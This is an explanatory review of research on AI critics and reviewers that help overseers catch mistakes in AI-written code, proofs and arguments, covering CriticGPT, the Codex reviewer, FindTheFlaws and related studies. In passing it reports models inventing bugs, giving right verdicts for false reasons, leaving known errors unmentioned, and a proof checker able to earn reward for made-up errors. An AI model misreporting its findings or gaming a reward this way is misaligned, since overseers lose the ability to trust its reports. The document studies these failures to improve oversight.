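# Which kinds of AI mistakes can be communicated to overseers in natural language

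## What it takes to tell an overseer about a mistake in words

An overseer is the person or model who decides whether an AI system's work is acceptable, such as whether a program can go into use, whether a proof holds, or whether an agent (a model that takes actions, such as editing files or filling in web forms) did what its user wanted. An overseer can check the work directly by reading it or trying it out. Increasingly, the overseer also has a critique, a text that states what is wrong with the work and usually where, often written by another AI model. Some mistakes can be explained in one sentence that the overseer can see is true. Others show only when somebody runs the program, works through the proof line by line, or compares the agent's report with what happened. Which mistakes belong in each group and how far an overseer can rely on the critique alone are empirical questions.

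Overseers turn to AI-written critiques mainly because AI produces more work than people can inspect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Reversals of merged changes did not become more common, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in quality, though that measure would miss slower damage.

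This is one unusually keen company, but the pattern shows up elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories for AI research and development, where humans reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI authorship. They typically reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among heavy users of agents, though, the review rate fell from around 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue and shallow or skipped review, and those who had adopted AI review did not report less trouble keeping up.

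Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that mistakes in AI-made research could also become harder to see. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't, and a model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. This is an argument about AI safety research, not a measurement. If it is right, an overseer reading without help is worse off than the review counts suggest. A critic model may not help much either if it shares training data with the model that did the work, because both could easily miss the same mistakes.

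### Five steps

A critique works only if five steps succeed. A person or model has to find the mistake and state it. The overseer then has to understand the statement, confirm that it is true of the work, and act on it by rejecting the work or getting it repaired. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed for about 59% of mistakes.

This report treats the steps separately because each can fail on its own. A model can correctly judge that an answer is wrong but give the wrong reason. An overseer can understand a critique and still accept it without checking, which is dangerous because a false alarm, a report of a mistake that is not there, may read as fluently as a true report. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) give an early look at how people handle the later steps. They trained a model at OpenAI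 to write critiques of code, then gave those critiques to paid reviewers as a starting draft. The reviewers often kept the model's comments unchanged and often deleted them, but they added their own less often. So the draft influenced much of what the reviewers considered, even though they felt free to delete parts of it.

### A mistake that fits in a sentence

A function is supposed to average the last k readings in a list `r`, but it adds up the slice `r[-k:-1]` and divides by k. For the readings [2, 4, 6, 8] and k = 2, it should return (6 + 8) / 2 = 7. In Python, a negative position counts from the end of the list, and a slice stops just before its second position, so `r[-2:-1]` contains only the 6 and the function returns 6 / 2 = 3.

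A critique of this could read: "The slice leaves out the newest reading, so [2, 4, 6, 8] with k = 2 gives 3 instead of 7; use `r[-k:]`." Anyone who knows how slices work can confirm this by hand. The list and the two results are a witness, meaning a concrete input, calculation or quotation that shows a mistake is real. An overseer who has a good witness does not have to trust the critic or even understand the rest of the program.

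The example has to be one where the faulty function gives a wrong answer. On [2, 4, 6, 0] with k = 2, the function returns 6 / 2 = 3, which is also the correct average, (6 + 0) / 2. The fault never shows when the newest reading is zero, so a developer who tested with that list would see a pass.

### Where reading is not enough

Suppose a critic claims that `sum([0.1] * 10)`, which adds ten copies of 0.1, equals exactly 1.0. Reading the code doesn't settle this, although it looks easier than the slice. Computers store such numbers as binary fractions, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, so the stored value is slightly too large and each addition can introduce a further rounding error. *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of Python's official tutorial, shows that adding ten copies of 0.1 with `+` gives a result that does not equal 1.0, but that `sum([0.1] * 10) == 1.0` is true.

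The difference comes from a change to `sum()` in Python 3.12, released in October 2023. According to the release notes, `sum()` now adds floating-point numbers by Neumaier summation, which keeps a separate tally of the digits lost to rounding and adds them back at the end. Older versions added the numbers in order, so the critic's claim is false for them. The version number alone doesn't establish whether the claim is true. A thread on Python's discussion forum, *How to tell sum, in Python 3.12, that it is adding floats?*, notes that the more accurate method applies "on most builds", and that `sum()` still uses plain addition for number types that programmers derive from the standard one. For example, adding 1 twice to 9007199254740992 gives a number ending in 994 with the standard type and 992 with a derived type.

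An overseer who knows every rule of binary arithmetic could still misjudge this line of Python, but running it takes a second. Information that comes from running a program, such as a failed test, a printed value or an error message, is called execution feedback. It applies to the machine that ran the program. A reviewer's laptop and a company's server may have different versions of Python and produce opposite results. Words can state this fact ("true from 3.12 on, false before"), but the overseer can't confirm it by reasoning alone.

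Running a program can also fail to reveal a mistake. For example, two processes might each store a reading and then add one to a shared count. If the count is 4 and both processes read it before either updates it, both write 5, so the count goes up by only one although two readings were stored. This fault is known as a race condition, and its standard reference is MITRE's *CWE-362*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The definition, reproduced on the University of Bamberg's *CWE-362* page, describes a "timing window" in which other code can change something that the first piece of code needs exclusive access to. This window may be so short that the fault doesn't appear in a thousand test runs.

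Here the written explanation could well be better evidence than a passing test. It gives an order of events that would cause the failure, rather than an input, and it is short enough to follow on paper. But the overseer cannot tell from it whether a lock elsewhere in the program keeps the second process out. If one does, that order of events is impossible and the critique is a false alarm.

### Four questions to ask of a mistake

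Four differences between these examples might determine how well a mistake can be described in words. These are guesses, and any of them could turn out to matter little.

Localisation means naming the line, proof step or agent action where a mistake was made. This makes sense for the slice, where the mistake is in one place. It is awkward for the race condition, which lies in how two sequences of steps interleave, because no single line is wrong on its own. McAleese and colleagues point out that complex bugs in real programs can be spread over many lines and may be hard to localise or explain, and that they had not looked at such cases.

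A mistake is easier to explain if it has a short witness, meaning a small example that makes it appear. Four numbers are enough for the slice, but no reader will work through a witness with a million rows of data. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common short witnesses are. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months and sorted them by what it takes to make each one appear. A specific input was enough for 74.3%. Another 10.8% needed a particular environment, as the `sum()` example does, and 3.8% needed somebody to look at the output. Some of the specific inputs may be long, so the share of bugs with a witness that fits in a comment is probably lower than 74.3%.

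The overseer needs some outside knowledge to understand a mistake. Even the averaging example requires one outside fact, that the newest reading was supposed to count, and usually more are needed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that AI code reviewers did markedly worse on one company's private code than on public projects, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the wider project. That result is about finding mistakes, and it leaves open whether an overseer who lacks the same knowledge can confirm a correct report.

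Some mistakes are omissions rather than wrong lines. With the slice repaired, the function returns 8 / 2 = 4 for the single reading [8] with k = 2, because it divides by two however many readings there are. The function lacks a rule for short lists, but no line contains a slip like the one in the slice. A critic can quote a wrong line, but it has to argue that a missing one should be there. Paina and colleagues found that missing branches for kinds of input the program supports made up 18.0% of the bugs maintainers fixed and only 7.7% of those that AI agents reported. This fits the idea that omissions are harder for AI critics. It fits equally well with the idea that omissions require more outside knowledge, since one must know which inputs the program promises to handle. In that case, missingness itself would not explain the difference.

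### Counting what a critic finds

We can measure how well a critic does by its recall, the share of real mistakes that it reports, and its precision, the share of its reports that describe real mistakes. Suppose a program contains eight mistakes and a critic makes ten reports. Six of the reports describe six different real mistakes, and the other four are false alarms. The critic's recall is 6/8, or 75%, and its precision is 6/10, or 60%.

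McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but that longer critiques also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints. A critic's recall, the share of known bugs it catches, therefore means little unless we also know how many reports the overseer has to read. Yang and colleagues count only the first five comments in each review. Under that limit, the best reviewer they tested caught 71.9% of the known bugs in public projects.

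Both measures also require a list of the real mistakes, and for ordinary work nobody has a complete one. Paina and colleagues show how much this can distort the result. They asked agents built on ten models to search whole projects for bugs and compared their reports with the bugs maintainers had fixed. No agent's precision exceeded 8.1%, but most of the reports that matched none of those fixes appear to be real bugs. A panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of them, and to confirm a bug it had to demonstrate it on a realistic input, in effect producing a witness. The researchers graded 180 reports by hand and mostly agreed with the panel.

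The list of bugs was incomplete. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in those projects within five to ten years, but only 2,457 had already been fixed. Measured against those 2,457, a critic that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix would have had a precision of only 26% to 47%. Low precision may therefore mean only that the critic reported real bugs that were missing from the list.

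### Planted errors

Researchers usually get round this by planting errors, so that they know what a critic should find. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into AI-written code. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and checked that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a specific bug to look for than when they judged critiques without one.

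Planting bugs has a drawback as a way to study which mistakes can be described in words. Somebody has to write a description of each bug, so mistakes that resist description are unlikely to be included. The instructions for *FLAWS* (2025), a set of errors that models inserted into scientific papers, explicitly required each error to be "detectable from the text alone". That is reasonable for a test of reading, but it excludes mistakes that show only in the data or when somebody runs the code.

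Planted errors can also look natural individually and still be a poor sample of real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work. Yet 46.4% of the model's faults were condition errors and 21.9% were boundary errors, which are clean textbook bugs with one cause. Among the real students' programs, 28.3% fell into a category called "Other". *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a similar contrast in mathematics, where language models' errors form tight clusters and human errors scatter. In both comparisons the authentic mistakes are human, so neither shows how planted errors differ from the ones an AI system makes unprompted, which may also be rather uniform.

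Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested one AI reviewer on both planted and real errors. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 machine-learning papers, and the reviewer caught more than 70% of those that undermined a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a concern similar to the stated reason in 26% of cases and matched the reason exactly in 16%. The two tests differed in other ways that also help explain the drop. The 70% covers only the most serious contradictions, the withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, and some of the withdrawal notes were so vague ("a flaw in Lemma 9") that a correct critique might not count as a match.

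## Knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why

A judge, meaning a person or model that assesses an answer, can call the answer flawed without being able to point to the flaw. Anyone who records only the verdict won't know whether the judge could identify the flaw.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) measured the difference between knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why. Language models had only just become good enough to write useful critiques. The researchers trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. Readers can confirm this from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

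People who saw up to eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They could have just accepted more complaints, so the researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with critiques. The share of reported flaws that the summaries' writers considered valid was 73% without critiques and 71% with them. The task was easy compared with checking code or proofs, taking people around ten minutes at most, and the researchers warn that the gain might not carry over to harder tasks.

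### Producing, judging and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether their models could detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention. They compared the models' abilities to produce, judge and critique answers by measuring the quality of the answer that each ability led to. For producing, they used the average quality of a single answer. For judging, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated as less likely to be flawed. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each of two answers, a person decided whether the critiques were valid and how serious they were, and the answer with the less serious critique was chosen.

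Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. A perfect judge choosing between two answers fails only when both are wrong, which happens 25% of the time, so it picks a correct answer 75% of the time. If the model picks a correct answer 70% of the time when it judges for itself, but a person relying on its critiques does so only 60% of the time, the ten-point gap comes from errors that the model can detect but doesn't communicate to the person in words.

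Models were better at judging summaries than at critiquing them, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the models grew. They were also better at judging on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique has to name a condition that the answer violates. But they were better at critiquing on reading-comprehension questions and on six-digit addition, where a critique names one wrong digit. For example, if a model gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, the critique only has to say that the 5 in the hundred-thousands place should be a 4.

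A model can be better at judging answers than at critiquing them without having a reason it fails to state. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a summary's author by style and have learned that this author is often careless. Its verdict would then be right more often than chance without being based on a flaw that anybody could check. The measure also favours critiques in one respect, because a person filters out the bad critiques but not the bad verdicts. The size of the gap between judging and critiquing is therefore hard to interpret, though the evidence that it exists for summaries seems fairly solid.

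Later work extended the encouraging results to code, notably with CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI. It also suggests that models sometimes leave out what they know because of what they are asked, rather than because they cannot put it into words. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) put eight models in the role of a court judge and planted an error in the material from counsel. The models adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they openly corrected it only 9% of the time. When the prompt stated the judge's obligation, the correction rate rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 53% to 84%, while the rates of two other models did not change. So for some models, failing to mention the error was more a habit than an inability. It is less clear how often the models noticed the error, since a model that remembered the real case could avoid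 the error without noticing it.

The reply format can also affect whether a model reports a problem. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four models check answers that cited internet standards, some of them out of date. They counted an error as caught only if the model said that the cited standard had been replaced. On 24 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro said this 23 times when it had only the texts of the old and new standards, but just once when the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. The researchers then let the models report that the record conflicted with the evidence, and Gemini did so for 14 of the 24. It had apparently noticed many of the conflicts before but had no obvious place to report them. The other three models rarely or never used the new option, so they may really have been deferring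 to the record.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

To check whether a judge has named the true flaw, researchers need a trustworthy account of that flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects such accounts from experts for five datasets.

For two of the datasets, models wrote arguments without being told to insert errors. For the medical one, two clinicians answered each exam question and wrote down what was wrong with GPT-4's argument, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The other dataset, CELS, has 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The models had to argue for both possible answers to each question, so half of the arguments defend a wrong one. At least two experts reviewed every sentence, and judges' scores count only the sentences where a majority of the experts agreed.

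The other three datasets have planted errors. For the first, GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts, most with doctorates, rewrote the majority to make the errors harder for a non-specialist to spot. The experts also marked the first wrong step. For the second, GPT-4 corrupted 95 solutions to problems that apply theorems from mathematics, science and finance, and the researchers checked the corrupted solutions by hand. For the third, GPT-4 put bugs into Python programs, and programmers who called a program wrong had to supply a witness, meaning an input on which it fails.

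A judge in these tests reads a solution, calls it correct or flawed, and explains why. The judge gets one score for whether its verdict matches the experts' label and a second for its explanation. To score the explanation, another model compares it with the expert's and gives credit only if both explicitly mention the same error. On the science and theorem problems, this must be the first error in the solution.

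The two scores can be far apart. On the science questions, OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions but named the same error as the expert in only 61.8%. It therefore rejected at least 34% of the flawed solutions with an explanation that did not match the expert's. The older GPT-4o rejected 74.9% and named the same error as the expert in 41.0%.

Several things could produce a gap that large. One is a general tendency to reject solutions, since o3-mini also rejected 44.5% of the correct ones. A judge can also work out the answer itself and reject any solution that reaches a different one, without finding the step that went wrong. Some of the mismatches are probably disagreements about where the first error lies. Even a model that saw the correct solution next to the flawed one picked the same first error as the experts only 73.8% of the time, so 100% agreement is not a reasonable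 expectation.

The version of *FindTheFlaws* published at the AAAI conference (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) added newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows the best model's result on each measure. F1 here measures how well a model identifies correct work, combining precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1.

| Material | Verdict (F1) | True error named by best model | True error named in comparison |
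|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, shown both solutions) |
| Theorem problems | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, shown both solutions) |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (one programmer) |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 81.9% | 58.7% (one lawyer) |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
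| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% (three clinicians) |

Models from 2025 already named most of the errors, and on medical questions the best result rose from 66.2% to 80.4% between the two versions. Today's models probably do better. The human score in medicine was low partly because the clinicians often disagreed. They chose the same answer on only about half of the questions the researchers kept, so the "true" error there is one clinician's opinion. The Lojban expert could appeal to fixed grammar rules, and matched the original annotators' explanations far more often. This fits the idea that mistakes are easier to state when a shared rule settles them, although the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

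### A right verdict for a wrong reason

In one of the theorem problems, the task is to decide whether the rational numbers (fractions and whole numbers) form a group under the operation a ∘ b = a + b + 3. A group needs, among other things, an identity element, which leaves every number unchanged when combined with it, and associativity, which means that (a ∘ b) ∘ c always equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). The rational numbers do form a group under this operation, but the flawed solution's answer is that they don't.

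Its mistake is in step 2, on associativity. When computing a ∘ (b ∘ c), it uses ordinary addition for the outer operation and so leaves out a 3. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, (1 ∘ 2) ∘ 3 = 6 ∘ 3 = 12 and 1 ∘ (2 ∘ 3) = 1 ∘ 8 = 12, so the two sides agree. The flawed step would give 1 + 8 = 9 for the second expression. Step 3 correctly gives the identity as −3, since a + (−3) + 3 = a.

Suppose a judge rejects this solution and explains, "Step 3 is wrong, because the identity element has to be 0." The verdict is right and earns full marks on the first score, but the explanation is false, and step 3 was correct. A student who followed the explanation would conclude that there is no identity element, which would further support the wrong answer. A second judge who gave the true critique, "Step 2 drops a 3; try 1, 2 and 3," would remove the only objection to associativity and so reverse the conclusion.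 Both judges would get the same score if only their verdicts were counted.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly reported a bug in code but gave the wrong cause. The program removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry's memory if nothing else is using it, and then writes the entry's name to a log. If the memory has been freed, the last step still reads it, a fault known as use-after-free. The model reported a use-after-free, but it relied on an outdated comment suggesting that the entry was gone after the first step, so it blamed a harmless line between the first and last steps. A developer who changed only that line would leave the real fault in place. A second model, asked to check the explanation, relied on the same comment.

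Two security experts read four models' explanations of their verdicts on 64 vulnerable functions and the 64 repaired versions. They found fabricated or uncheckable claims in about 60% of the explanations that came with a correct verdict. But the models' verdicts were right only 46% to 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. Many of the correct verdicts must therefore have been luck, and a lucky verdict can hardly come with a sound reason, so that rate of flawed explanations is a poor guide to judges that are usually right.

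Hu and colleagues propose having the model fill in a form that lists where the program allocates, frees and uses each piece of memory. A checker, mostly ordinary software, then compares the entries with the code. By their measure, this exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that a model judge misses when reading free-form prose. The false claim about the cache would appear in the form as a "free" entry for a line that frees no memory.

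Training can also encourage models to give false reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model that checks proofs could earn full reward for predicting the right score even if it invented the errors it cited, so its developers added a second check on whether those errors exist.

People also find it hard to catch flaws in an argument for a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues had annotators read an argument by GPT-4 that reached the right verdict on each of 648 Python programs, and the annotators found problems in 323 of the arguments. Some problems were minor, such as an explanation that wasn't specific enough, and usually only one of the two annotators objected. In a separate test made from such arguments, the best model in the AAAI version identified the annotated problem 40.1% of the time, and a second programmer did so 26.4% of the time. Both did much better on the broader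 set of program arguments, most of which reached a false verdict. A correct conclusion seems to make readers less likely to notice flaws in the argument for it, though the low human score also suggests that programmers disagree about what counts as a problem.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded separately whether people noticed that an AI judge was wrong and what they did about it. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. For each rating, they then saw an AI system's score and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, and 26 of these planted errors were usable.

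In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts said they disagreed with 44% of the AI scores that contained planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, identifying 29% of those that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. However, they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases with a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI judgement without changing their own ratings.

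This is weaker evidence of inaction than it sounds, because the experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores. An expert who gave a video a 4 and then sees the AI give it a 1 should usually disagree with the AI and keep the 4. It is more worrying that the experts rarely revised their scores when the AI's were correct, but many of their first scores may already have been close enough.

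The AI sometimes gave reasons that an expert could have used. In one video on cell division, the narrator places the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI pointed this out, while all twelve experts had at first accepted the explanation as essentially correct. An expert can check the error in a biology textbook, so it is much like the mistakes that a short critique with a witness can convey.

The researchers kept only planted errors that an expert could check against the video. But each error was a wrong score on a five-point scale rather than a false statement about one line or step, and the experts' own first ratings agreed only moderately. The catch rates are therefore weak evidence about code or mathematics, where one failing input or one wrong step can settle a dispute. The effect of error size doesn't transfer directly either. A four-point error on a five-point scale is easy to notice,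 but the faulty slice in the averaging function differs from the correct one by two characters and can make the result wrong by any amount. An agent may already have done harm by the time an overseer notices anything. A closer test for code would give reviewers a change with a false AI comment, and record whether they doubted the comment and whether they merged the change.

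## Bugs found by reading a program and bugs found by running it

An AI reviewer can check a program by reading it or by running it, and the choice affects what it can tell an overseer. A reviewer that finds a bug by reading can usually point to the faulty line, while one that finds it by testing has an input and a wrong result but may not know the cause. OpenAI has described an AI reviewer that could only read programs, CriticGPT (2024), and one that can also run them, the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex.

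### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT on a model from the GPT-4 family. It took a request and the code ChatGPT wrote in reply, quoted passages of the code, and commented on what was wrong with each. The programs were short and mostly in Python, and CriticGPT was given no other files.

Most of CriticGPT's training data consisted of programs in which contractors had planted bugs. The contractor who planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write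 critiques that this model rated highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

Contractors rated critiques more consistently when they had a planted bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, and the researchers suspect inconsistent ratings were the reason. Training a critic therefore poses the same difficulty as using one, which is that somebody has to confirm its claims are true.

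The system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the final one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it quoted. The size of the bonus set the balance between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones, meaning faults in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had noticed and described. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons. Because a person had already found every natural bug, that set excludes bugs that people overlook. Planted bugs were harder to spot, and contractors preferred model-written critiques of them more than 80% of the time. The models also caught many more of the planted bugs than people did.

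The contractors in this comparison had a median of five years' experience in Python. They typically took about 50 minutes per program, and they could run it and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT beat them without running anything. The researchers attribute the difference first to the contractors making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs, rather than to any advantage of reading a program over running it.

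CriticGPT's critiques also contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs than human critiques, although fewer than ChatGPT's. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but had fewer false alarms, so the contractors seem to have mainly filtered the drafts. Raters preferred these critiques to purely human ones in 60% of comparisons, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own.

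In a side experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a program. On the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics named the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found models that could detect more flaws in summaries than they could state, but a model can apparently also state a bug in code that a classifier misses.

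### A fault that one sentence conveys

One test question is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer converts the requested path to an absolute one and checks whether it starts with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT commented that this check is insecure because users could get around it with symlinks or similarly named directories.

A reader can easily confirm the part about names without running the program. The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` starts with `/safedir` but leads to a different directory, so the function would open the file. CriticGPT didn't give this example, but any reader who understands the comment can think of one in a few seconds.

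The part about symlinks takes more knowledge to check. A symlink is a file that redirects to another location, so a link inside `/safedir` can lead to a file outside it. The reader has to know that Python's `abspath` function tidies up the text of a path without following links. The comment's suggested fix, `os.path.commonpath`, also works only on the text of the path. It compares whole directory names, so it would reject `/safedir_old`, but a symlink would still get through unless the program resolved it first. A developer could therefore confirm the diagnosis, apply the fix and still have the symlink bug.

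CriticGPT also criticized this function for opening files only for reading and for having error messages that might reveal sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues say that it overstated how serious these problems were. In comments on a short encryption program, CriticGPT wrote that two libraries with the same name could clash and that the program discards a tag that would reveal tampering. The researchers note that at least one of these bugs is invented. A reader who doesn't know the libraries can't tell which, because both comments are specific and sound plausible.

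### What CriticGPT was not tested on

The path check is a single expression, so a comment attached to it is a natural way to report the bug. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines, which is an important limit on the 63% result. CriticGPT's format, which attaches every comment to a quoted passage, favours faults confined to one place. The training data favours them too, because a contractor who plants a bug in a short program will usually edit a line or two. The researchers also found that training taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so a critic can learn not to report mistakes that people don't think to plant.

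The researchers found that critiques made no significant difference to how often contractors picked the correct solution to hard programming contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, using a critique of each. They could not run either solution. The researchers had to sample ChatGPT many times to solve such hard problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution and couldn't spot the bugs. Current models would surely do better than this early critic. Still, in every case, a single failing test would have shown the contractors which solution was wrong.

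### The Codex reviewer

According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer in Codex compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the actual change, follows the change's connections to the rest of the project, and runs code and tests to check how the program behaves. Maja Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, described the reviewer with its other developers a few months later.

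Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 made many important comments in this set-up but also raised many false alarms. When GPT-5 could search the whole repository (the project's collection of code) and run programs, it found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Additional training for code review improved the results further.

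It is unusual for a reviewer to catch more bugs and also make more accurate claims. CriticGPT could catch more bugs only by making more claims, some of which were false. A reviewer with more information can test a suspicion before reporting it, for example by searching the project for a lock that would rule out a suspected race condition. But that search only requires reading code. Trębacz and colleagues added repository access and execution together, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from running code.

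The ratings behind this comparison are also less reliable than a test result. They come from experienced engineers who judged the reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. In a talk with the same title as the article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even such engineers find it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code is correct. Even with familiar code, Trębacz several times thought a Codex comment was wrong and discovered it was right only after an hour of digging.

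### What a comment has to be worth

An hour is a lot to spend on one comment, and the developers of the Codex reviewer take that cost into account. They want it to report the findings with the highest value, which they define as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review comment has a 60% chance of being correct and that the bug would take 120 minutes to deal with later. Checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 because the developer changes code that was fine. The comment saves an average of 0.6 × 120 − 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 49 minutes, so the reviewer should make it. If checking takes an hour instead, the saving falls to 72 − 60 − 8 = 4 minutes. If the comment includes a failing input that the developer can try in two minutes, the saving rises to 62 minutes.

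With these numbers, a comment that takes 15 minutes to check is worth making if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If it takes an hour, the chance must be more than 57%. The formula therefore sets a higher bar for mistakes that are harder to explain. A reviewer that follows it won't mention many suspected bugs that take long to confirm, unless the bug would do a lot of damage. A busy team may well want that, even though it means never learning about those suspected bugs.

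Trębacz and colleagues say they gave up some recall to keep developers' trust, because people ignore or switch off a noisy reviewer. When they use automatic checks to train models that write code, the checks flag as many potential mistakes as possible, since nobody has to read the reports and false alarms matter less.

The formula also assumes that whoever checks a comment reaches the right conclusion. If Trębacz had given up after ten minutes, a correct comment would have taken up that time and saved nothing. Trębacz and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that developers will treat a review without complaints as proof that the code is safe, when the reviewer may just have had nothing it was confident enough to report.

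### How often developers acted on the comments

The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages are at best a rough guide to the reviewer's precision. Authors often made the change with Codex's help, and accepting a suggested fix can be easier than checking whether it was needed. Developers may also agree with a comment but put off the work.

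The seven-point difference has at least two plausible explanations. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may make the same misjudgments as the writer. Or the people who submit AI-written code may know it less well and be less inclined to act on a comment about it. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two figures close enough to suggest that oversight hasn't weakened much. But the figures cover only the comments that the reviewer made. Any bugs that both the writer and the reviewer missed would produce no comments, so they wouldn't affect either percentage.

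A second experiment is more concerning. The researchers varied how much computation the reviewer could use and measured its recall on known issues in OpenAI's own code. Even with a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. But as they reduced the computation, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. This may be because AI-written bugs are harder to find, although the two sets of bugs may differ in other ways.

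An earlier AI reviewer had reported every issue in that test set and a person had confirmed each one, so the set contains only mistakes that somebody had already managed to communicate in words. The test can measure whether a reviewer finds these mistakes again, but not how many others both the earlier reviewer and the person missed. A reviewer with more time gets no credit for finding a new bug.

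### People reading and people testing

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the kinds of bugs that human reviewers find by reading a program with the kinds they find by running it, though none of the OpenAI results includes this comparison. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985, journal version 1987), Basili and Selby asked 42 students and 32 professional programmers to look for 34 faults in four programs of 145 to 365 lines. The original programmers had made most of the faults, and the researchers planted the rest.

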